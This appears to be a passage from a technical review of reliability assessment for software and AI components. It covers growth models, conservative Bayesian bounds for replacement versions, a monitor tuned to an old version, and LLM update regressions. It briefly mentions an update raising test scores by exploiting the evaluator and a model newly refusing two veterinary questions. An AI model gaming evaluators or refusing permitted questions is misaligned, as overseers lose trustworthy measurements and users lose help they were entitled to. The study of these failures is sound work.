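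Finally, the models require a stable operational profile, and Musa and Ackerman tell testers to choose test cases in proportion to how often each kind occurs in use. Littlewood and Strigini state that engineers could not use growth data from one environment to predict the failure rate in another. Two years later, Wohlin published an attempt at something close to this, a recalculation of a telephone exchange's reliability. Hong and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI, whose performance depends more on its environment.

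Drift can completely hide reliability growth. If the program in the Goel-Okumoto example moved after 100 hours to conditions that triggered its remaining faults three times as often, its failure rate would jump from 0.37 to 1.1 per hour, slightly above its initial rate. Someone who saw only the failure times might conclude that the repairs had achieved nothing. Drift can also be mistaken for growth, since a fleet's failure rate can fall as winter turns to summer even if its software has not improved.

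### Adapting the models to AI

Hong and colleagues propose a framework that keeps the disturbances in the surroundings apart from the system's ability to handle them. Disturbances of several kinds, such as unfamiliar objects, noisy sensor data or deliberate attacks, arrive at rates that can vary with time. Each kind has its own probability of causing a failure, which depends on properties of the system such as its ability to recognize unfamiliar inputs. The overall rate is

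failure rate = Σ (arrival rate of disturbance j) × (probability that j causes a failure)

Suppose a car meets an unfamiliar object once every five hours and fails on 5 per cent of these objects. Its camera also produces a noisy image once an hour, and the car fails on 0.1 per cent of these images. The total failure rate is 0.2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.001 = 0.011 failures per hour. If drift doubles the number of unfamiliar objects, the rate rises to 0.021. If retraining instead halves the chance of failing on each unfamiliar object, the rate falls from 0.011 to 0.006.

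This separation suits a component that changes through both updates and its environment. In the published formula, however, only the disturbances vary with time. The system's own properties stay fixed, so an analyst would have to estimate new failure probabilities for each version. The framework also does not resolve the hardest problem, which is how to model the arrival of disturbances when the environment, the data and the algorithm affect one another.

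Hong and colleagues mention another software reliability approach, which includes a random term in the fault detection rate to account for uncertainty in the operating environment. In 2021 they knew of no application of this approach to an AI system. Researchers have fitted the simpler growth models to road-test records of self-driving cars. In a laboratory study, Faddi and colleagues fitted them to an image classifier under attack.

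### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Even if all the assumptions held, testing could establish only moderately low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the test records of a command and control system. After its 40th failure, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 time units, and testing had taken 6,380 units, about 22 times as long. After the 130th failure, the estimated mean time was 1,054 units, but testing had taken 74,364, about 70 times as long. This ratio rises because testers find the frequent faults first, as in the Musa-Okumoto model.

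In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how long it would take to test an aircraft system with a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. That target corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so a tester with a single copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average for one failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait would still be 114 years.

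They then ask whether a growth model could shorten the test. Their data come from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.00077 as programmers removed its first six bugs. A straight line fitted the logarithms of these probabilities fairly well. The calculation runs as follows:

1. At ten inputs per second, the flight target allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.
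2. If the line continues, the program reaches this level after the removal of 23 bugs.
3. Bug 23 causes a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs.
4. At 0.1 seconds per test, finding that bug alone takes about 340,000 years.

The last bug in each of the six programs in the experiment would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find. Butler and Finelli repeat the calculation for a slow system that receives one input a minute and that testers can run a thousand times faster than real time, and still get 19 to 66 years. These estimates favor the growth models because they rely on a line fitted to a few bugs remaining accurate over many orders of magnitude.

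A test without any failures gives the best possible result, but it proves surprisingly little. Littlewood and Strigini analyze it with Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with the evidence. For an observer who starts with no useful belief about the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further time t after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To expect even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first see a billion. A strong prior belief in the program's reliability would reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that to reach even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand, an observer must essentially believe in the million before testing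 starts.

A good record with earlier products does not easily justify this belief. If a development method has met its target in all n past projects, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the expected chance of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in a row give 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this figure optimistic, because it assumes that the projects are alike.

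Other work shows that measuring software reliability is still worthwhile. *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) combines reliability predictions with safety criteria, risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, and argues that this could increase trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) finds that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Both are compatible with the 1993 results, which concern extreme requirements.

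Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems so that no single piece of software needs such a low failure rate. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which analysts may never assume a pfd below 0.0001 for safety-critical software. In the car with a backup brake monitor, for example, the detector needs a pfd of only 0.001 because the monitor handles most of the misses.

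If a detector meets 3,000 obstacles without a miss, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than 0.001, with 95 per cent confidence. At one obstacle every ten hours of driving, this test takes 30,000 hours, or three weeks for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a week. If the developer releases a new version every fortnight, no version runs long enough to pass the test on the road.

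### Retraining as a repair

Hong returned to growth models for learned components in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026). The paper proposes counting as a repair each retraining and each change to the rules on what a system may do. Its broader programme follows an established industrial practice in which engineers record every failure, find its cause, correct it and check whether the correction worked. The AI version would compare the number of failures over time before and after each change. For systems that modify themselves, the paper recommends treating every update the system keeps as a repair with its own version record and independent tests.

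Calling retraining a repair need not imply that it helps. Pan and colleagues warn that an update can damage earlier abilities, and that a higher test score can come from exploiting the evaluator. They suggest using the model version as an explanatory variable, together with the documents, tools and memory settings that the system uses. A common form for such a variable would be

failure rate at time t under version v = λ₀(t) × exp(γ_v)

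The curve λ₀(t) includes effects common to all versions, such as the season, and γ_v measures how version v's failure rate differs from that of a reference version. If γ_v is −0.5, version v fails about 39 per cent less often than the reference version.

The analyst needs data that separate the effect of an update from the effect of changing operating conditions. If every car switches to version 2 on the first day of winter, the analyst cannot tell whether a change in the failure rate came from the update or the weather. A staggered rollout helps because both versions run at the same time, although the comparison is fair only if the cars that update first are used in similar ways to the rest. Even then, the uncertainty can be large. Suppose version 1 fails 20 times in 10,000 hours and version 2 fails 12 times in another 10,000 under the same conditions. The best estimate is a 40 per cent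 reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 70 per cent to an increase of about 23 per cent.

Pan and colleagues have not fitted a growth model with version as a variable. They list this among the tasks for future research and identify the lack of suitable records as the main obstacle. Researchers would need a field dataset that links each failure to the exposure and the exact configuration, and Pan and colleagues know of none for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools).

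Their proposal also leaves open how to connect the versions. They hold that evidence from one configuration may no longer be valid after the prompt, model or tool changes. An analyst who takes this literally would estimate each γ_v separately and restart the count with every version. A growth model instead assumes that γ_v follows a pattern across versions, so data from earlier versions help to estimate the latest value. That reduces the testing each version needs, but only if the pattern continues through the next retraining.

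## How much an old version's record says about a new one

Restarting the failure count with every version discards the old record, and pooling the versions assumes that the update did not change the failure rate. A compromise is to assume only that the new version is probably no worse. For example, when version B replaces version A, which has a long record, an assessor might be 99 per cent confident that B fails no more often than A. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate what the assessor can then claim about B. The claim is surprisingly weak until B has passed some tests of its own.

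### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a full prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before testing. Few assessors can justify one in such detail, and when the record contains few failures or none, the parts they had to invent can decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, needs only a few prior beliefs and reports the worst conclusion compatible with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to a self-driving car in five steps:

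1. Choose the claim. Here it is 95 per cent confidence that the car has no more than 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the paper's figure for human drivers in the United States in 2013.
2. State only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Before road testing, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car meets its developer's goal, a rate 100 times lower. This confidence might come from simulations, or from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods.
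3. Consider every prior distribution that agrees with these beliefs. There are infinitely many.
4. Update each of them with the test record, here a number of miles without a death.
5. Report the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

A theorem identifies the worst prior, so the others don't need to be checked. It puts a probability of 90 per cent on a car that exactly meets the goal and 10 per cent on a car just above the human rate, because road tests are least likely to expose an unsafe car when it exceeds that rate only slightly. The odds in favor of the safe car start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1, so the evidence has to raise the odds by a factor of 2.11. The safe car has a 99 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death and the unsafe car has a 47 per cent chance, which gives the required ratio.

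A classical test, which uses no prior beliefs, would need 275 million miles. Conservative inference would need more, 476 million, if the assessor were only 10 per cent confident beforehand that the goal was met.

### A replacement for a component with a known failure rate

In the simplest case that Littlewood and colleagues consider, the assessor knows A's pfd, p, and believes with confidence c that B is no worse. In the worst case B is exactly as good as A if the belief is right, and fails on every demand if it is wrong:

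expected pfd of B ≤ c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.99, the bound is 0.011, eleven times A's pfd, and 0.01 of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. The expected pfd is also the probability that B fails on its next demand, so a basic event should use it. In the car with the backup brake monitor, using the bound would raise the calculated collision probability from one in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000.

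A version that fails on every demand is easy to detect. Under the formula for a tested replacement, ten successful demands reduce the bound from 0.011 to 0.00135, and 1,000 reduce it to almost exactly 0.001. Further tests cannot lower it below 0.001, because B may be only as good as A and the assessor has not expressed a belief that it is better.

To get below this floor, the assessor has to allow that A may have been much better than its record could prove. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with a 50 per cent chance that A has no faults at all, 99 per cent confidence that its pfd is at most 0.001, and 90 per cent confidence that B is no worse. After 10,000 successful demands, the bound on B is 0.000037, and it keeps falling with more tests. A small program that shuts down a reactor could conceivably be free of faults, but hardly anyone would believe this of a learned detector. The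 assessor could instead use a full distribution for the detector's pfd as version A, including some very low values. If c is below 1, this lowers the floor but does not remove it.

### Why A's distribution is an optimistic prior for B

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using A's distribution as the prior for B, then updating it with B's tests, is optimistic even if B is certainly no worse than A. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose A's pfd is either 0.0001 or 0.1, with equal probability. B's pfd is 0.0001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so B is never worse than A. B then passes 100 tests.

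An assessor who uses A's distribution for B assumes that B's pfd in the bad case is 0.1. A component with that pfd would almost never pass 100 tests, so the assessor arrives at an expected pfd of about 0.0001. But B's pfd in the bad case is 0.01, which makes it safer than A but also makes its faults harder to find, and it would pass 100 tests 37 per cent of the time. The correct expected pfd is 0.0028, 27 times higher than the assessor's estimate.

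The error is smaller in the paper's own examples, but it grows with testing. In one example, A's pfd follows a beta distribution with a mean of about 0.001, and B is certain to be no worse than A. After 10,000 successful demands, using A's distribution for B gives an expected pfd of 0.000083, whereas the conservative value is 0.000138. After 100,000 demands, the conservative value is about three times the one from A's distribution.

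### A new version of a self-driving car

Suppose version A of the car has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the developer replaces it with version B. The assessor is 99 per cent confident that B is no worse. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior then consists of three cases. If B also drives 19.1 million miles without a death, their formula gives:

| Case | Probability beforehand | Chance of both clean records | Product |
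|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both meet the goal | 0.89 | 0.990 | 0.8815 |
| A and B are both at the human rate | 0.10 | 0.383 | 0.0383 |
| A is almost perfect, B is just above the human rate | 0.01 | 0.812 | 0.0081 |

Only the first case counts as safe in this calculation, so the confidence in B is 0.8815 divided by the total of 0.9279, or 95 per cent. In the third case, A's miles hardly matter, because an almost perfect A would have had a clean record anyway. (The formula assumes that no car can have a rate below one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since tires and engines can fail too.)

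If the assessor were certain that B is no worse than A, the third case would disappear, A's miles would count in full as evidence for B, and B would need no further testing. At 80 per cent confidence, Zhao and colleagues report that B needs around 170 million miles, though their formula gives 177 million. One sentence in the paper describes the target as 100 times safer than human drivers, but the calculation uses the human rate.

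B therefore needs about two and a half times as many miles as A did, despite A's good record and a belief that favors B. The assessor had a direct 90 per cent belief that A met the goal. For B, the assessor has stated only how it compares with A, which guarantees no more than a 70 per cent probability that B meets the goal. Zhao and colleagues write that ignoring what is known about A may be unwise, but that comparing the results with and without that knowledge can be informative.

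The same theorem applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city and the assessor believes the new city is no more dangerous than the old one. It can therefore handle some kinds of drift as well as updates. Littlewood and colleagues cite the first Ariane 5 as a case in which a similar belief about a new environment was wrong.

### When more evidence for A hurts B

At first, each additional mile that A drives without a death reduces the testing that B needs. At 99 per cent confidence, B needs no testing once A has driven about 93 million miles. B needs testing again once A's total passes 14 billion miles, and when that total reaches 20 billion, B has to drive about 59 million. At 80 per cent confidence, B has to drive at least about 161 million miles, however far A drives.

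A car that only just meets the goal would have about two fatal accidents in 20 billion miles. Driving that far without one suggests that A is better than the goal, perhaps almost perfect. But under the worst prior, an almost perfect A always comes with an inadequate B, so the probability of the third case rises.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, expect readers to reject this pairing as absurd, since experience would not normally support it. They suggest that an assessor with such a prior may have left out relevant knowledge, made a mistake in translating the evidence into beliefs, or found an extreme version of something plausible.

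A milder form of the pairing is quite plausible with retraining. Suppose A and B are independent results of the same training process, which produces detectors that vary in quality by chance. If A happens to be better than 99 per cent of such detectors, B has only a 1 per cent chance of matching it, so an exceptionally good version is hard to replace safely.

### Stronger beliefs

Salako and colleagues show how further beliefs can reduce the testing that B needs. The simplest is a separate belief that B meets the goal. With 69 million miles for A and 90 per cent confidence in the goal, the formulas from the two papers give these requirements for B:

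| Confidence that B is no worse | Miles for B, goal belief for A only | Miles for B, goal belief for both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 11 million |
| 95% | 73 million | 47 million |
| 80% | 177 million | 81 million |
| 50% | 303 million | 81 million |

In the last column, the requirement levels off at 81 million miles once the confidence that B is no worse than A falls below the 90 per cent confidence in the goal. Below that point, an assessor doesn't need a precise estimate of the confidence in B. But 81 million miles is still more than the 69 million B would need if the assessor ignored A and relied only on the confidence in the goal.

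One could also believe that B is equally likely to improve on A whether A is good or bad. Under this belief, an excellent A is less likely to be followed by a poor B. The belief suits a change such as an added safety check, but not the two independently trained detectors described above.

### Correlated tests

All these results assume that each mile or demand is an independent test. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one video frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next, so its failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for this with a model that has two parameters: the pfd, x, and the probability λ that another failure follows a failure. The chance of passing n tests in a row is

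(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n−1)

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. A component with a pfd of 0.01 then passes 300 tests in a row about 5 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average, the chance rises to 73 per cent, and the same clean record is much weaker evidence of a low pfd. The assessor needs to know only how likely the tests are to be positively or negatively correlated, not the value of λ.

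*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also covers records that contain failures. In some situations a record without failures gives less confidence than one with a few, because a clean record may only mean that the tests were strongly correlated, while a few isolated failures suggest that they were not. The paper also finds that testing can be futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence, since favorable results eventually reduce that confidence further. In other situations, assuming that the tests are independent does no harm.

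*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the most general result for a single version. The assessor divides the pfds into any number of ranges and gives each a probability. A formula gives a lower bound on the probability that the software will handle its next m demands. For example, an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the pfd is at most 0.001, and who has seen 1,000 successful demands, can claim at least a 36 per cent chance of another 1,000. As the ranges become narrower, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

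Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The worst prior for bounding the probability of failure on demand (pfd) differs from the worst prior for forecasting performance on future demands. Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them gives optimistic results, so an assessor cannot use one cautious prior for every claim.

### Where the confidence comes from

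The weak point of the approach is c, the confidence that B is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified it. They suggest 0.5 as a cautious value after a bug fix, reasoning that programmers improve software more often than they damage it.

Whether a confidence of 0.5 is enough depends on the claim. For a known pfd of 0.001, a confidence of 0.5 and 1,000 successful tests give a bound of about 0.0013, only slightly worse than with 0.99. In the vehicle example, a confidence of 0.5 requires 303 million miles, which is more than the classical test requires without any beliefs.

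Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for c. The developer may have used a better method, though a good method can still produce an unusually bad version. Removing known defects usually helps, and records of earlier repairs show how often it did not. The strongest argument applies when B is A plus an independent safety monitor. A would then have failed on every demand on which B fails, unless adding the monitor introduced a new fault.

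Retraining offers no such guarantee, but comparing the two versions directly can help. In the earlier example, retraining corrected 300 of a detector's misses and introduced 200 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favorable to the new one would occur about four times in a million. An assessor could be very confident that the new version is no worse on that mix of images. The comparison is much weaker evidence about conditions that are rare in the test set, and it does not measure deaths per mile.

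A better component can also make the whole system worse. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this can happen when the component's specification does not match what the system needs. In the earlier winter example, retraining improved the detector but made collisions more likely. Anyone using c in a fault tree should therefore ask whether the top event has become less likely, not only whether the detector makes fewer errors.

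The developer's history of updates is another possible source of evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records, an observer would need to see 98 successful replacements in a row to be 99 per cent confident in the next. With a release every fortnight, that would take almost four years, and someone would have to establish each time that the new version was no worse. Zhao and colleagues caution that not every update is an improvement, even when the overall trend is upward, especially where machine learning is involved. They suggest simulations before each release, libraries of regression tests (which check whether old abilities still work) and restrictions on training. For a retrained network, high confidence seems achievable for common errors that a test set can measure, but much harder to justify for rare and fatal ones.

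### Equivalence claims in regulation

Regulators have accepted informal versions of the same claim for years. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) process, the maker of a new medical device must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a change leave the system "globally at least equivalent" in safety. According to Littlewood and colleagues, neither rule has been stated in formal probabilistic terms. A regulator who accepts the claim and then treats A's record as B's in effect sets c to 1.

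IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, counts operating experience only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions, so a system with a new prompt or a retrained network would start with no record. Salako and colleagues consider this too "Draconian", because small changes rarely ruin a system and the old record remains relevant. They concede that it is hard to calculate how much less relevant it becomes.

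Frequent updates also weaken equivalence claims. If each of 20 successive versions has an independent 99 per cent chance of being no worse than the one before, the chance that none is worse than its predecessor is about 82 per cent. If each version is allowed an error rate 2 per cent higher than its predecessor's, the rate can rise by almost half over 20 updates.

The FDA can authorize changes to AI devices in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance on these plans, first finalized in December 2024, calls for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new submission for each one.

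The plan fixes the test before the new version exists, so c can be estimated. Suppose 80 per cent of a manufacturer's retrained versions are no worse than the original, and the protocol passes 95 per cent of these but only 20 per cent of the worse ones. The probability that a version that passes is no worse than the original is then 0.76/(0.76 + 0.04), or 95 per cent. If the protocol passed 60 per cent of the worse versions, that probability would fall to 86 per cent. Comparing every update with the version that the FDA originally authorized, as well as with the version just before it, would also prevent small losses from accumulating.

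## Experiments on updates, prompt changes and ageing data

The most direct way to find out whether a new version is worse is to give both versions the same test. Sheng and Lu (2026) did this for five updates of small open language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They looked for negative flips, which are inputs that the old version got right and the new version got wrong. Each model always output its most probable next word, so repeating the test should produce the same flips.

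The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy, and flips are a share of the old version's correct answers.

| Update | Exam: gain | Exam: flips | Maths: gain | Maths: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
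| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

Accuracy rose in nine of the ten comparisons, but all ten produced negative flips. On the 3,000-question exam, Qwen 3 answered about 63 more questions correctly than Qwen 2.5. It answered roughly 428 questions correctly that Qwen 2.5 had got wrong, but got roughly 365 wrong that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly.

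Some of the flips on the exam are probably lucky guesses that the newer model didn't repeat. The models had to choose an option without working through the question, and Qwen 2.5 was right only 42 per cent of the time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) separated luck from real change by asking two versions the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each, with some randomness in the choice of words. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, 306 questions improved reliably and 254 became reliably worse. On these questions, the number of correct answers out of ten typically changed by nine, which would almost never happen by chance.

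Cacioli also reports that the 254 losses fall below a threshold for chance, 299. The losses may still be real, because the threshold appears to come from randomly swapping the version labels. Swapping labels leaves the size of each change intact, so the test can only show whether gains outnumber losses. Cacioli's results for Llama 3 and 3.1 are harder to use because the paper gives two conflicting totals of changed questions, 591 and 426.

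Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at physics, economics and psychology. A law firm and a physics department could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same update.

### A monitor tuned to the old version

Negative flips matter most when another component was designed around the old version's errors. Suppose an update lowers a component's error rate from 5 per cent of inputs to 4 per cent, but 1.5 per cent of inputs are newly wrong. The other 2.5 per cent are errors that the old version also made. A monitor tuned to the old version catches 90 per cent of the old errors and 20 per cent of the new ones:

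| | Component errors | Monitor misses | System failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| New version: old errors | 2.5% | 10% | 0.25% |
| New version: new errors | 1.5% | 80% | 1.2% |
| New version: total | 4% | 36% | 1.45% |

System failures almost triple although the component has improved and the monitor is unchanged. In a fault tree, the update changes both inputs to the AND gate. The component's error probability falls from 0.05 to 0.04, but the monitor's probability of missing a component error rises from 0.10 to 0.36. An analyst who updated only the first number would predict a system failure rate of 0.4 per cent. To keep the system as safe as before, the monitor would have to catch at least 83 per cent of the new errors.

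The figures in this example are invented, but the proportion of new errors, 38 per cent, matches a real result. In Sheng and Lu's maths test, Qwen 3 got about 82 of 1,319 problems wrong, and Qwen 2.5 had solved 31 of them.

The monitor's catch rate of 20 per cent is less certain. In the closest test, Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. When they picked the requests where the new model's confidence score was lowest, they caught 40 per cent of the negative flips in one experiment, 15 per cent in another and none of the 17 in a third. Picking requests at random would have caught about 10 per cent. The old model also gets some of these requests wrong when the new one would have been right, so catching flips doesn't guarantee higher overall accuracy.

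Another approach is to train the new version to keep the old one's correct answers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), which made negative flips a standard measure, proposed this for image classifiers. Its method, focal distillation, trains the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old model classified correctly, because plain imitation would also preserve the old model's mistakes. In the paper's experiments, using a group of models as the reference reduced negative flips further without lowering accuracy.

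Xie and colleagues applied the measure to language models in the same year. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues introduced MUSCLE, which trains a small add-on to make the new model more compatible with the old one. According to Cacioli, it reduced negative flips by up to 40 per cent. If a method achieved a 40 per cent reduction in the monitor example without changing the total error rate, new errors would fall from 1.5 to 0.9 per cent of inputs and system failures from 1.45 to 1.03 per cent. The system failure rate would still be twice the original, so the monitor would need retuning as well.

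### The same prompt on a new model

Customers often replace a model and keep the prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, using models that grade how well a passage answers a search query. They compared the models' grades, from 0 to 3, with those of human assessors. One prompt, UMBRELA, asks for a grade directly. The other, EXAM, has the model check the passage against a list of questions, and the grade is based on the results.

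When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with the assessors on one set of queries fell from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent with the UMBRELA prompt but rose from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent with the EXAM prompt. A second set of queries showed the same pattern. Whether the update improved agreement therefore depended on the prompt, which supports treating the prompt as part of the version.

Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0 per cent for this update under UMBRELA. This must be a share of all judgments, not of the older model's correct judgments as they describe it, which means that the newer model got almost half of those correct judgments wrong. Agreement was below 61 per cent on both sets of queries, so losing 28 per cent of the correct judgments could lower it by at most 17 points, but it fell by more than 20.

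Smaller updates caused fewer new errors. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, 2.3 per cent of judgments became wrong under the same prompt. Across three repeat runs of each Gemini Flash model, overall agreement changed by less than 0.1 points, so random variation is unlikely to explain the larger differences between versions.

Rolling back an update can also cause negative flips. Between Llama 3 and 3.1, 6.7 per cent of judgments became wrong and 21.8 per cent became right, so returning to Llama 3 would make that 21.8 per cent wrong again.

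These numbers can't be used directly as failure probabilities for other tasks. A grade of 2 where the assessor gave 3 counts as an error here, although many search engines could tolerate it. Human assessors also disagree with each other about such grades.

### Edits to the prompt

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, kept the model fixed and changed the prompt. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts of two smaller models in up to three rounds, after seeing which answers were right and wrong. The final prompts then faced questions that GPT-5 had not seen:

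| Task | Model | Questions | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing hearsay in court | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 |
| Recognizing hearsay in court | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 |
| Following format rules | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 |
| Removing private details | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 |
| Academic exams | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 |

Accuracy barely changed in the two hearsay results, but the outcome changed for 35 per cent of the questions in one and 27 per cent in the other. The privacy task shows that a better prompt need not turn correct answers wrong.

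Developers who measure a prompt on the questions they used to tune it will underestimate its error rate. Across 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the tuning questions and by 5.2 points on unseen ones. For GPT-4.1 Mini on hearsay, the error rate fell from 24 to 4 per cent on the tuning questions, but only from 29 to 27 per cent on the unseen ones. An analyst who used the tuning figure as the probability of a basic event would enter 0.04, when the better estimate is 0.27.

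The test sets are small and each prompt was run only once, so some of the changed answers are noise. Mitra and Mahmud saw answers change when they reran an unchanged prompt. On the 49 hearsay questions, a gain of two percentage points is a single answer, which is weak evidence that the new wording is better.

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) studied prompts for detecting toxic comments as providers updated the hosted models behind them. Mitra and Mahmud cite its finding that 10.9 per cent of individual predictions regressed across updates. In 87.9 per cent of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some previously correct predictions still became wrong.

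### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of a hosted model with an earlier version is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same tasks, including deciding whether a number is prime. In the first version of the paper, accuracy on this task fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost the ability.

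Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They took this to mean that the test had measured a change in the default answer rather than a loss of skill.

Chen and colleagues later used an even mix of primes and composites, and accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Accuracy on any mix is the average of the accuracies on primes and on composites, weighted by their shares. If accuracy on primes was the same in both tests, the even mix implies that the March version recognized about 70 per cent of composites and the June version nearly all of them. The apparent effect of the update then depends on the test:

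| Share of primes | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 84% | 51% |
| 10% | 73% | 90% |

About one number in nine between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, so on numbers drawn at random from that range the June version would look like an improvement because it would answer "composite" nearly every time. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of the June results, but it fits the March version less well, because a model that always answered "prime" would score only 50 per cent on an even mix of primes and composites.

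The failure rate in the code test depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *Test Before You Deploy* cites a fall from 52 to 10 per cent in the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran each answer unedited. A programmer could ignore the marks, but a system that passed the answers straight to an interpreter would have failed nine times in ten.

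Random variation cannot explain changes this large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version twice, its answers differed 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. The paper also cites a newer comparison in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

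Even a fixed release can behave differently later. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 after seven weeks. The order of the options affected the model's answers about half as much as before, while the effect of rewording the question was the same to three decimal places. The model had also begun to refuse two veterinary questions. The drop in the order effect was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, although two larger comparisons showed a change in the same direction.

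Customers can find out when such a change happens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted services every hour for over four months by recording the probabilities that each model assigned to a single next token (a word or part of a word). At GPT-4.1 prices, checking one service this way would cost about 14 cents a year. The method gives an approximate date for the change, which helps divide failures and hours of use between versions, but it does not show whether the error rate rose or fell.

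### Models tested on later data

Ageing experiments keep the model fixed and let the data change. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from four industries, including healthcare and finance, and tested them on progressively later data. Quality declined with age in 91 per cent of the combinations of model and dataset. This figure does not measure the size of the decline, though it is often quoted as if it did.

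Some models deteriorated gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then got worse quickly. Two types of model trained on the same data could also age differently. A single ageing rate for all learned components would therefore be hard to justify, and even a model's own past errors may give little warning of a sudden decline.

The Wild-Time benchmark (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) has five datasets, which include hospital records, American yearbook portraits, satellite photographs and news headlines. Models train on data up to a certain date and are then tested on unused data from the same period and on data from later years. Performance averaged about 20 per cent lower on the later data, and existing methods for handling such shifts did not reliably close the gap.

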